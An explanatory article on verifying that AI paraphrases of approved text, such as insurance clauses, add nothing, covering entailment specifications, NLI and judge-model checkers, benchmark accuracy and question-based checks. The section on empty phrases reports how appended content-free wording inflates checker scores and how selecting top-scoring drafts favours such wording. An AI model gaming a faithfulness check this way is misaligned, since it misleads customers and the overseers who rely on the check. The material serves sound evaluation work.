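# Can we verify that an AI paraphrase adds nothing to its approved source?

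## What does it mean to restate a text without adding to it?

Insurers, banks, airlines and hospitals explain their rules to customers in text that lawyers or compliance staff have approved in advance. Much of this text is hard for customers to understand. A language model can write a new, plainer version for each customer and each question. Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser*, part of a commercial chatbot toolkit, uses a language model to reword a fixed reply template based on the conversation so far. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms. One reason they give for caution is the case of an Air Canada passenger whom the airline's chatbot misled about its fares.

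A company that uses a model to paraphrase text for customers wants the wording to change but the content to stay the same. The model may restate the text but must never add to it. The *approved source* is the text that the company has authorized for customers, and it is the only permitted basis for the reply. An *addition* is any content in the paraphrase that the approved source does not support. An *omission* is content in the approved source that the paraphrase leaves out.

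Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean agreement with a given source, as distinct from agreement with the world, so a true addition is still unfaithful if the source doesn't support it. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) built test data for faithfulness from text at the travel company Expedia. One correct summary sentence gave the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. They had a model write two unfaithful versions of it. One changed the sum to 899.50, and the other kept the sum but added that it was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. That remark may well be right, but it counts as unfaithful because nothing in the customer's transcript supports it.

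How much a true addition matters depends on the task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) says that correct outside information could improve a summary. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) treats any such information as undesired when the task is strictly bound to its input, as in translation. An insurer's reply is like a translation in this respect, because nobody has approved an added sentence about how fast the insurer usually pays, even if it is true and helpful.

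### An insurer's sentence and five paraphrases

Suppose that an insurer has approved one sentence about cancelled trips, and that a model has produced five rewordings of it.

| Label | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | We may pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days. | |
| A | We will pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days. | "may" became "will" |
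| B | We may pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate within 10 days. | "30" became "10" |
| C | We may pay for a cancelled trip. | the condition is gone |
| D | We may pay for a cancelled trip only if you send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days. | "if" became "only if" |
| E | Good news: we may pay for a cancelled trip. You just need to send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days. | a cheerful opening, two sentences for one, "you just need to" for "if" |

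A, B and D each differ from the source by a single word or number. C is the source cut short. E keeps the "may", the certificate and the 30 days, but changes the tone and how the parts are connected.

To judge such cases, we need to define when one text follows from another. One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) reports a looser working definition, which requires only that a person who reads and trusts the first text would infer that the second is most likely true. This difference is harmless in a search engine but matters more in insurance, where "we will most likely pay" and "we will pay" are different commitments.

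Entailment also runs in one direction. In an example from the same survey, "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails that the Mona Lisa is his work, given the rule that whatever a person paints is that person's work. The reverse does not follow from that rule, because a person's work could be something other than a painting, such as a symphony.

Entailment covers a text's *asserted content*, which is what it literally states, but readers take in more than that. For example, writing that some of the nurses were helpful suggests that others were not. An inference like this, drawn from how or why something was said, is called an *implicature*. A text's *conveyed content* is everything a specified reader takes from it, including what it only suggests.

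By the textbook definition, two texts are paraphrases if each entails the other. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) explains that an entailed text holds a subset of the information in the text that entails it, so when entailment runs both ways, neither text contains anything extra. The two texts can have almost no words in common. Ordinary usage is looser. In the annotated collection behind *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64 percent of the pairs that people accepted as paraphrases entailed each other. In another 28 percent, entailment held in one direction only, and in 8 percent the annotators found no entailment at all. One of these last pairs matched having a higher chance of getting something with getting it, which is close to the difference between "may pay" and "will pay". Asking a model to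 paraphrase a text is therefore not the same as asking it to add nothing.

### The specification

Let S be the approved source, P the paraphrase, and K the background knowledge the company allows the paraphrase to rely on. The symbol ⊨ means "entails".

1. **Nothing asserted is added:** S and K together ⊨ p, for every claim p that P asserts.
2. **Nothing is omitted:** P and K together ⊨ s, for every claim s that S asserts.
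3. **Nothing conveyed is added:** for a specified reader, what that reader takes from S supports everything that the same reader takes from P.

The first two conditions together make up Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis's logical definition of paraphrase. Separating them is useful because people often want one without the other. The standard case is sentence compression. In one example, a human editor shortened a sentence saying that Mother Catherine, 82, would attend the hearing on Friday to one saying only that she would attend. The short version follows from the long one but omits the hearing and the day. Such omissions can be serious in customer text. Baral (2026) observes in *LexFlip* that a missing qualifier in a news summary leaves the reader mildly misinformed, whereas a reader whose insurance clause lost one may turn out to be uninsured.

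The third condition depends on who the reader is. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a statement as attributable to a source if a "generic hearer" would affirm the sentence "According to [the source], [the statement]". They told their annotators to reject output that was misleadingly worded or lacked important context, so their test covers more than literal claims. However, Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in culture and expertise. An insurer can improve on the generic hearer by describing its reader, for instance as an adult policyholder with no legal training.

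An empty reply meets the first condition because it makes no claim that could fail. So does a reply such as "Would you like to learn more?", which *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts in a separate class called No-Fact. A system could therefore score perfectly on additions by never giving any information. The second condition rules this out, provided that S contains something beyond K.

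A verbatim copy is the other extreme. Every sentence entails itself, so a copy meets the first two conditions whatever K contains. It also meets the third if the reader and the context are the same. Rashkin and colleagues show why context matters with the reply "he was 25 years old", which can't be checked until earlier turns of the conversation establish who "he" is and what time is meant. The meaning of the insurer's sentence also depends on context. It describes a rule on a page of general conditions, but the same words may come across as a yes when pasted in as the answer to "My doctor's note is in the post, so am I covered?"

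A company needs to check for additions when an AI rewords its approved text, but not when the company quotes that text in the setting it was approved for.

### What may the paraphrase take for granted?

No rewording can be justified from S alone. Even replacing "doctor" with "physician" relies on knowing that the words mean the same thing. Ding and colleagues measured how often the verdict depends on the contents of K in the neighboring task of summarization. They treated knowledge of the language as part of every document and all other knowledge of the world as separate. A sentence counted as "Out-Dependent" if the document alone did not entail it but the document plus outside knowledge did. For example, one source reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary follows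 from the source only if the reader knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9 percent of the sentences that models wrote were Out-Dependent, so the verdict on them depended on what the judge could assume.

The insurer faces the same problem if a model turns "within 30 days" into "within a month". The meaning stays the same if K equates a month with 30 days. But if K follows the calendar, a month counted from 1 July runs to 1 August, and the customer gains a day that the insurer never offered.

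Legal definitions show why the choice of K matters. In everyday speech "automobile" and "vehicle" mean nearly the same thing, and a model asked for plain language will swap them. In Quebec law, Beauchemin and colleagues point out, an automobile moves by mechanical force, whereas a vehicle may move by mechanical or human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. If the approved source covers "your automobile" and the paraphrase covers "your vehicle", the paraphrase adds the customer's bicycle to the coverage, at least when K includes the statutory definitions, but it passes when K includes only the everyday equivalence.

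This example also shows why the third condition must supplement the other two rather than replace them. A customer who treats the two words as synonyms understands both texts the same way, so the paraphrase conveys nothing extra to that customer. But it still literally promises more than the source, and a court may read it literally.

Making K broader to settle borderline cases weakens the test, because any claim that K entails by itself is also entailed by S and K together, whatever S contains. If K included every true statement, the iPhone remark would pass along with every other true remark, and the test would check for truth instead of faithfulness. A broad K can also hide omissions. If it includes the insurer's terms, a paraphrase can leave out any of them and K will fill the gap. A worse problem arises if K contradicts S, because the two together then entail every claim under classical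 logic. Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge never conflict, but an insurer can't assume this if its deadline is shorter than the industry's usual one.

So K should be small and written down, and should contain only the language, arithmetic, and whatever definitions the company has approved. Someone must still decide whether K includes the company's usual practice. If the insurer never pays without a certificate, and K includes that practice, then the "only" in paraphrase D follows from K. A checker is any automatic test that accepts or rejects a paraphrase against its source. When a language model is used as a checker, it has its own K, which nobody has listed.

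### Why similarity scores cannot test the rule

The oldest automatic tests of paraphrase score how similar two texts are. Some count shared words or the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Others convert the texts into vectors, called embeddings, and compare them sentence by sentence or, as in the widely used BERTScore, word by word.

The first objection to a symmetric score is that it does not depend on which text is the source. Suppose the approved source is the insurer's sentence and the reply repeats it, then adds "We settle most claims within a week." If the two texts swap roles, the reply omits that sentence but adds nothing. The score is the same in both cases, so no threshold can reject the first reply and accept the second. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), which maps entailment among prompts, accordingly trains one of its models with separate objectives for similarity and entailment.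 The similarity objective uses squared distance, which is the same in both directions, while the entailment objective uses a score that includes a penalty for asymmetry between the vectors.

Some scores do have a direction, such as the recall version of BERTScore, which checks for material missing from the second text. This hardly helps, because these scores respond to wording, and the edits that matter to an insurer barely change the wording. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, compared embeddings of a long sentence announcing that funding "may be available" and edited versions of it. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

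Baral tested this systematically on French sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. Each of 373 sentences received one small edit, such as "must" to "may", "before" to "after", "all" to "certain", or an amount multiplied by ten. On average the edited pairs still shared 93 percent of their words. Baral then asked what share of a metric's working range the edit used up:

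margin = (score of identical pair − score of edited pair) / (score of identical pair − score of unrelated pair)

The margin is 1 if a metric scores an edited pair as low as an unrelated pair, and near 0 if it scores the edited pair almost as high as an identical one. One version of BERTScore gave 1.000 to identical pairs, 0.982 to edited pairs and 0.193 to unrelated pairs, a margin of 0.022. All seven embedding and BERTScore metrics, including the recall version, had margins between 0.022 and 0.039.

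*FinNuE* (2025) tests whether BERTScore gives altered financial sentences higher similarity when their figures are closer to the original. It is reasonable to expect this of a similarity metric, but even a metric that did it perfectly would not help the insurer, because a deadline changed to 31 days would still score as almost flawless.

A newer family of metrics drops the comparison of words and puts the question to a language model. Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, introduced ParaPLUIE. It gives a model two sentences, asks whether they mean the same thing, and computes

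score = log( probability of "yes" / probability of "no" ),

so that zero is a natural dividing line. On a hand-made set of 200 tricky pairs, with items such as "He can't take the joke" beside "He can't take the joker", the word-overlap score BLEU rated the false paraphrases higher on average than the real ones, 0.24 against 0.18. ParaPLUIE, with a few worked examples in its prompt, averaged 6.87 on the real ones and −12.79 on the false.

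The follow-up paper, *-PLUIE* (Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), switched to French pairs in which annotators had replaced words with either synonyms or words that merely look alike. About a third of the pairs were true paraphrases, so the older metrics, whose best threshold accepted every pair, were right 33 percent of the time. The PLUIE variants were right 67 to 75 percent of the time, but even at the most accurate setting, about a third of the pairs accepted were not paraphrases. These variants used Phi-4 and Llama 3, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so error rates should have fallen since.

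Even with a better model, the question "Do these mean the same thing?" is still symmetric, so a "no" leaves open whether the paraphrase added something or left something out. The question is also vague, and its wording changes the standard. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested a small Llama 3 model on the same sentence pairs under different instructions. When asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", the model wrongly accepted 9.3 percent of the non-paraphrases and missed 11.8 percent of the paraphrases. When asked whether they were "semantically equivalent", it wrongly accepted 1.2 percent and missed 41.0 percent. People do not share a fixed standard either. A specialist in semantics and a student independently labeled 338 closely similar pairs, and their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

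Baral also prompted a general language model to act as a checker, or judge model, and had it score the edited statutes out of ten for legal meaning. Clauses whose legal force the edit had reversed still averaged 6.69. The score was 4.72 when the edit turned a duty into a permission, but 8.02 when it turned a permission into a duty. Paraphrase A's change from "may" to "will" is in the same direction as the edits that scored higher.

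A natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, responded most strongly to the edits. Scoring each pair in both directions and keeping the lower score gave a margin of 0.670, compared with 0.370 for the judge. Baral warns that negations and swapped quantifiers are close to what such models are trained on, so the margin may partly reflect that similarity, and the test included no harmless rewordings for comparison. Although a sentence always entails an exact copy of itself, the same model put the probability of entailment for such pairs at only 78 percent on average.

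## How does an entailment check look for additions?

An entailment check automates testing of the specification's first condition, that the paraphrase adds no assertions. It uses an NLI model or a judge model to estimate whether one text supports another. Researchers call the supporting text the *premise* and the text being tested the *hypothesis*.

### From two texts to one verdict

The method has four steps:

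1. Split the paraphrase into sentences or into *atomic claims*, short statements that carry one piece of information each.
2. Pair each piece with the source. If the source is long, split it too, and pair every piece of the paraphrase with every piece of the source.
3. Score each pair. An NLI model gives three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neither, which is labelled "neutral".
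4. Combine the scores into one number, and accept the paraphrase if that number is above a threshold.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, set out a simple version for checking summaries of news articles. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, then

support for sentence j = the largest E(i, j) over all source sentences i

score of the summary = the mean support over all summary sentences j

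The first line takes the largest value because one supporting sentence in the source is enough. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the three sentences of a summary had support scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and nothing in the article backed the third sentence. When they gave the same NLI model the whole article and summary at once, the estimated probability of entailment was 0.91. Scoring the sentences separately exposed the addition, but the mean of the three scores was still 0.67.

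Suppose the insurer's system writes this reply: "We may pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days. A certificate sent on day 20 is in time. We settle most claims within a week." The third sentence is an addition, and the three sentences score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10. The mean is 0.68, so a checker that applies a threshold of 0.5 to the mean accepts the reply. Applying the same threshold to the minimum score, 0.10, would catch the addition. The mean is even less sensitive to one addition in a longer reply. With nine supported sentences at 0.98 and one addition at 0.10, it rises to 0.89.

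The minimum fits the specification better because the rule requires support for every claim, but it can reject sound replies. If a checker passes each sound sentence 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it passes a sound reply of ten sentences only 60 percent of the time.

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) compared the two rules in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, using 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained errors that ChatGPT had written on purpose. The mean was better at ranking faulty summaries below sound ones, scoring 0.683 against 0.633, where 0.5 is chance. The minimum had the better F1 score, 0.648 against 0.623, so it better balanced catching faulty summaries with avoiding false alarms. Both rules performed weakly, and choosing the right one can't make up for a noisy model.

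The harmonic mean is a compromise that drops sharply when any one score is low. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, use it to combine separate scores for names, relations and quantities, so that correct names don't hide a wrong sum of money. The harmonic mean of the insurer's three scores is 0.25.

### From sentence pairs to trained fact-checkers

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models failed. Laban and colleagues report that one team used such a model to choose among candidate summaries and ended up with more errors than before. Another team got 52 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task. Laban and colleagues blamed a mismatch in length, since NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and a news article has dozens of sentences.

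Their tests partly support this. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of sound texts that a checker accepts and the share of faulty texts that it rejects. Guessing scores 50. An NLI model trained on one standard collection of sentence pairs scored 56.4 on whole texts and 70.3 sentence by sentence. After training on a second collection as well, the model scored 72.1 either way, so better training could also remove the weakness that splitting made up for.

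AlignScore is a later checker trained on seven kinds of language task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text under test into sentences. It keeps each sentence's best score against any chunk, then averages those scores, so it can hide an addition, as SummaC can.

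Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, made training examples that resemble the hard cases. For each fact in a claim, they had GPT-4 write two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, and then work all the sentences into a document. Removing one sentence gave a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. About 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 difficult ones from an existing NLI collection, were enough to train a small model. The model has only two labels, supported and unsupported, and "neutral" counts as unsupported.

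Meanwhile, general language models had become good enough to serve as judge models. They can assess whether the source supports the claim using only a prompt, without special training. In 2026 several companies also released *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

### How accurate are current checkers?

The main public benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues introduced with MiniCheck. Each test item is a document, a claim and a human label. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the task as deciding whether the context logically supports the statement. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote while summarizing documents or answering questions, without researchers planting errors. The test set now has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets.

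The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across eleven datasets. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 15,102 of the 16,371 claims in the largest dataset are supported. A checker that accepted every claim would be right 92 percent of the time on that dataset, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent.

| Checker | Type | Tested | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | NLI model on sentence pairs | 2024 | 67.9 |
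| AlignScore | model trained on seven tasks | 2024 | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck | small trained fact-checker | 2024 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | judge model | 2024 | 75.3 |
| Jev | decision model | 2026 | 78.7 |
| nimble-v4-max | decision model | 2026 | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | several models combined | 2026 | 79.5 |

The 2024 figures cover ten datasets and the 2026 figures cover eleven, so the gain of about four points since GPT-4 is approximate. The 2026 figures come from *GauntletScore* by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), and their company sells the last system in the table. The 95 percent interval for that system's score runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which is too wide to show which of the leading systems is best. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives a nearly identical 78.6 for Jev.

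An insurer needs to know the two rates behind the average. Across the eleven datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9 percent of the supported claims and rejected 77.2 percent of the unsupported ones, so it wrongly accepted nearly one unsupported claim in four. If these rates held for the insurer and 200 of 10,000 replies contained an addition, the checker would catch about 154 of the 200, miss about 46, and reject about 1,770 sound replies.

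Two checkers with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how often they accept unsupported claims, which is the error that matters here. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. Their balanced accuracy was nearly equal, at 73.3 for Jev and 73.8 for Astra. But Jev accepted 23.2 percent of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1 percent, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Jev cost 187 times less. Twenty-four unsupported claims got past both models, so requiring approval from both would still have let through 12 percent.

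The prompt in this test did not allow Astra to write out its reasoning, and Astra used no hidden reasoning in 407 of the 495 calls. A higher effort setting lowered its false-accept rate only slightly, to 13.1 percent, but Do Rosario and Atef did not try prompting it to reason. The figures may therefore understate what a current judge model can do. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the human labels, whose reliability a later section examines.

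### What the "entailment" label means

NLI models learn from examples that people have labelled, so the result depends on the question those people were asked. If the question uses the looser definition of entailment, which requires only that the second text is most likely true, people will label some plausible additions as entailment. For example, the insurer's sentence does not say that anyone at the company reads the certificate before deciding, but most people would think it very likely. A model that labels this claim "entailment" has learned the looser standard correctly but still accepted an addition.

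A higher threshold does not fix this, because the score estimates how likely the label is to fit, not how likely the hypothesis is to be true. If people consistently apply the label to very plausible statements, a well-trained model will score those statements close to 1.

A company that uses a judge model can write the stricter standard into the prompt. In their prompts, Do Rosario and Atef told both models to use only the evidence supplied and to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from that evidence, contradicted or embellished. The false accepts above still occurred under those instructions.

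Paraphrase A, which changes "may pay" to "will pay", shows how much the result depends on the label. Each text is one sentence, so there is only one pair to score, and the mean and minimum are the same. The correct label is "neutral" because the source leaves open whether the insurer will pay, and A removes that uncertainty. The two sentences don't contradict each other, because both would be true of an insurer that paid every such claim.

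A checker that looks only for contradictions will therefore accept A. Katwe and colleagues used such a checker, a version of SummaC that scores each sentence as one minus the probability of contradiction. A checker given the two texts in the wrong order will also accept A, because "we will pay" entails that payment is possible.

Even with the right label and order, Paraphrase A may pass under the looser standard, because someone who reads that an insurer may pay on receipt of a certificate could reasonably expect that it most likely will. Baral's judge model gave high marks to statutes in which a permission had become a duty, which suggests a similar risk. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard reports scores by dataset, not by the kind of wording that changed, so a good average does not show that a checker detects "may" becoming "will". An insurer would have to test that on its own pairs of sources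 and paraphrases. Paraphrase B passes even a perfect entailment check, as a later section explains.

### Errors from splitting

Splitting a text into sentences helps most when the text is long and nearly all correct. One part of LLM-AggreFact pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and only 57 of its 558 summaries are unsupported. GauntletScore flagged 33 of the 57, while one of its component models, which checked each summary as a whole, flagged 21. Hobbs and Hinson found 15 summaries in this set that the full system classified correctly and the component model did not. Eight of those 15 correct classifications depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time.

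Splitting sentences further into atomic claims can also reveal errors. One summary in *MiniCheck* says that some airlines blame weather and labor problems, which they call beyond their control, but that experts disagree. One of its four claims is that experts disagree about the weather. In the interview it summarizes, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one.

Yet Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they split every claim this way. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and AlignScore gained 1.1, but the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4 and one version of SummaC lost 3.3. Splitting the claims also made the checks cost two to four times as much. A good checker can apparently check several facts in one sentence without having them listed separately.

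Splitting can also change a sentence's meaning. The insurer's sentence is a conditional, so its parts can't be asserted separately. A model that splits paraphrase A might produce the claim "The customer sends a doctor's certificate". The source doesn't state that any customer has sent one, so this claim causes a false alarm. A worse error would be to reduce A to "A doctor's certificate can lead to payment for a cancelled trip". The source supports that claim, so the check would pass A without testing the word "will". Splitting could also drop the "only" from paraphrase D.

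A sentence's meaning may also depend on the sentences around it. Read alone, the second sentence of paraphrase E, "You just need to send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days", doesn't show what the certificate is for. The usual fix is to have a model rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for seven datasets, it changed between 11 and 57 percent of the claims in each dataset. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed the same, and the best MiniCheck model's accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

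Even a correctly extracted atomic claim may not show where the error lies. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, give the example "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations". Rejecting this claim does not show whether the company, the authority or the order is wrong. In their example, the investigation concerned Philips, and the police let it continue. They propose having a judge model describe each error in words instead.

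Checking parts separately also makes a checker stricter, which is a problem when the text is meant to reword its source. GauntletScore confirms a claim only if its parts hold. On one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily, it accepted 65 percent of the supported ones, while the component model, which read them whole, accepted 77 percent. On sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 71 and 88 percent. A sample of the Wikipedia errors included fair paraphrases that the system rejected and claims it did not confirm because a trivial detail was missing.

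An insurer's source text is usually short enough to use whole as the premise. It then makes sense to split only the paraphrase, and to split it into sentences rather than smaller pieces, so that "if", "only" and "may" stay with the words they qualify.

### A test on clinical-trial summaries

The check is useful only if it gives lower scores to text in which people find additions. Williams (2026) tested this in *Faithful by Design*, in a field with similar stakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trial records. Each model summarized every record three times, once each for doctors, patients and payers. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record. DeBERTa-v3-small, a small NLI model, scored each sentence against the whole record, and Williams averaged the scores for each summary.

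One person rated 51 of the 1,800 outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average rating of 1.55. Across those 51 outputs, the correlation between the NLI score and the overall human rating was 0.304, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95 percent interval for this correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.53.

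For unsupported claims the correlation was −0.058, so the score carried essentially no information about the error an insurer wants to catch. The same small sample of 51 cases limits this result too. The usual formula gives an interval from about −0.33 to 0.22, which excludes a strong relationship but not a weak one.

Williams explains the failure by saying that entailment measures whether a sentence is consistent with the source, so a plausible claim that contradicts nothing can score well. But a sentence can be consistent with the source without being entailed by it. An entailment model should label a claim "neutral" and give it a low entailment score when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If this model gave such claims high scores, it made an error that a better model might avoid.

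Other evidence also suggests that this checker was unusually weak. Its average entailment scores for the three models were only 0.16 to 0.25, so it seldom scored summaries as supported, even where they were accurate. Using the whole trial record as the premise may have contributed. Faujdar and Kadvani tested a larger model of the same family and found that its judgments got worse once the premise exceeded the 512 tokens it was configured for. Averaging over sentences could then have hidden any additions the checker did detect.

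The study is therefore good evidence against using a small, general NLI model with averaged scores to look for additions. It is much weaker evidence against entailment checks in general, since the leading checkers on LLM-AggreFact reject most unsupported claims. Williams also used the same NLI score to evaluate a system that gave the models extra medical literature, and found a small but statistically significant improvement of 0.0125. Because the score did not track unsupported claims, that improvement is not evidence that the system added less.

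### Can empty phrases raise the score?

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) examined whether checkers respond to facts or to surface features. They trained a simple classifier on features such as word overlap and used it to sort summaries into easy and hard cases. Every checker they tested, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, did worse on cases where surface features were misleading.

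Ramprasad and Wallace then appended phrases with no factual content. AlignScore's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when they added a sentence saying that the summary entails what the document discusses. MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when they added the words "The document discusses" after it. They chose these examples for effect, but on average, appended phrases still raised the scores of the NLI-based and specially trained checkers by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did.

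Averaging explains some of this, because an extra sentence with a high score raises the mean. It can't explain the whole PlayStation result, since even a perfect score for the second sentence would have brought the average only to 0.67. Scoring each sentence separately and taking the minimum would prevent an added sentence from raising the score, but it wouldn't help if the empty phrase were in the same sentence as the false claim.

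This matters even if nobody at the insurer is cheating, because a system that writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score will favor wording the checker overrates. Using entailment scores during generation, which a later section covers, carries the same risk.

The GPT-4o-mini judge barely responded to the empty phrases, but it preferred unsupported summaries more often when the source was false. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents they knew to be false, each with two summaries: one that followed the document, and one that was true in the real world but unsupported by the document. The judge preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the documents were accurate. An insurer could face this problem if a paraphrase replaced its unusual deadline with the one customary in the industry.

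Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the same tendency in larger judge models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B, which often accepted true statements that were absent from the source. The models also flagged missing details as errors, although they were told to check only what the summary said. Such a judge might reject paraphrase C for leaving out the certificate. That would be a useful warning, but a false alarm in a test for additions.

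High scores on LLM-AggreFact in 2026 do not show that newer checkers have overcome these problems. The benchmark consists mainly of text that models produced in ordinary use, so it doesn't test how a checker responds to appended phrases or to a source that conflicts with common knowledge. A company can test the first by appending a sentence such as "This reply reflects the approved text" to replies with known additions and seeing whether the verdict changes. It can test the second by changing the 30 days in the source to an unusual number and seeing whether the checker still accepts the unchanged paraphrase.

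## What can questions and answers reveal that entailment does not?

An entailment check gives a whole sentence one score, so whoever sees a low score still has to find the fault. A question-based check uses small questions, such as how many days the customer has, answers each one from both texts, and compares the answers. It can check for additions if the questions come from the paraphrase, or for omissions if they come from the source.

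### Questions drawn from the paraphrase

To look for additions, the questions come from the paraphrase:

1. Pick out spans of the paraphrase that could serve as answers, usually names and noun phrases.
2. Have a model write a question for each span.
3. Discard questions that the paraphrase itself doesn't answer, since they are badly formed.
4. Have a model answer the remaining questions from the approved source alone, with "no answer" as an option.
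5. Compare each answer with the one from the paraphrase, and average the results.

Suppose a reply includes "We settle most claims within a week." We can use the span "a week" to form the question "How quickly does the insurer settle most claims?" The source contains no answer, which suggests that the reply added this detail.

It is also a warning sign if a question has one answer in the source and a conflicting one in the paraphrase. The customer has 10 days in Paraphrase B and 30 in the source, so a question about the deadline exposes a change that an entailment check can't catch.

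Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, define the quantity that such a check estimates:

consistency of P = average, over questions q about P, of sim(answer to q from S, answer to q from P)

Here sim measures how similar two answers are, from 0 to 1. The average covers every question that someone might ask about P, so any real check relies on a sample. Their system's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings when it used five questions per news summary, 0.55 with 20 questions, and 0.58 with 50.

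Averaging can hide an error here too. Early systems measured sim by word overlap. "10 days" shares one of its two words with "30 days", so the pair scores 0.5. If two other answers from B match perfectly, the mean is 0.83.

### Questions drawn from the source

A check for omissions takes questions from the source and has a model try to answer them from the paraphrase. Paraphrase C, "We may pay for a cancelled trip", shows why both directions are necessary.

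| Question drawn from | Question | Answer from the source | Answer from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Who may pay? | the insurer | the insurer |
| C | What may the insurer pay for? | a cancelled trip | a cancelled trip |
| Source | What does the customer send? | a doctor's certificate | no answer |
| Source | By when must the certificate arrive? | within 30 days | no answer |

C passes the forward test because both of its own questions get matching answers. The source would also produce the first two questions, so C answers two of the source's four questions, which is a coverage of 0.5.

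A reversed entailment check would also reject C, because C does not entail the source. But the question check also returns the two unanswered questions, so a reviewer can see what to put back. A later section covers other measures of omission, such as the one Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) propose in *COVERAGE-TRACE*.

### From QAGS to QAFactEval

Wang and colleagues' system, QAGS, uses only forward questions. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its correlation with human ratings was 0.55, against 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which reword their source much more, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.13. In a separate test of 373 sentence pairs, QAGS picked the sound sentence 72.1 percent of the time, against 70.0 percent for the best entailment model tested, a difference of about eight pairs.

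A month later, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) introduced a similar check in *FEQA*. It treats the span from the summary as the expected answer, so a model answers each question only once, from the source. Durmus and colleagues left out summary sentences copied from the article, which are easy to judge. On the remaining CNN and Daily Mail sentences, FEQA's correlation with human ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.03 for an entailment model. The entailment model gave high scores to unfaithful sentences that shared many words with the source, a weakness that later training reduced.

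*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added the reverse questions and combined both directions into one score. That score had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, averaged over four qualities of a summary, including relevance and fluency, compared with 0.14 for the paper's version of QAGS. For factual consistency alone, however, the forward questions had a higher correlation (0.47) than the combined score (0.42). An insurer should therefore keep the scores for the two directions separate.

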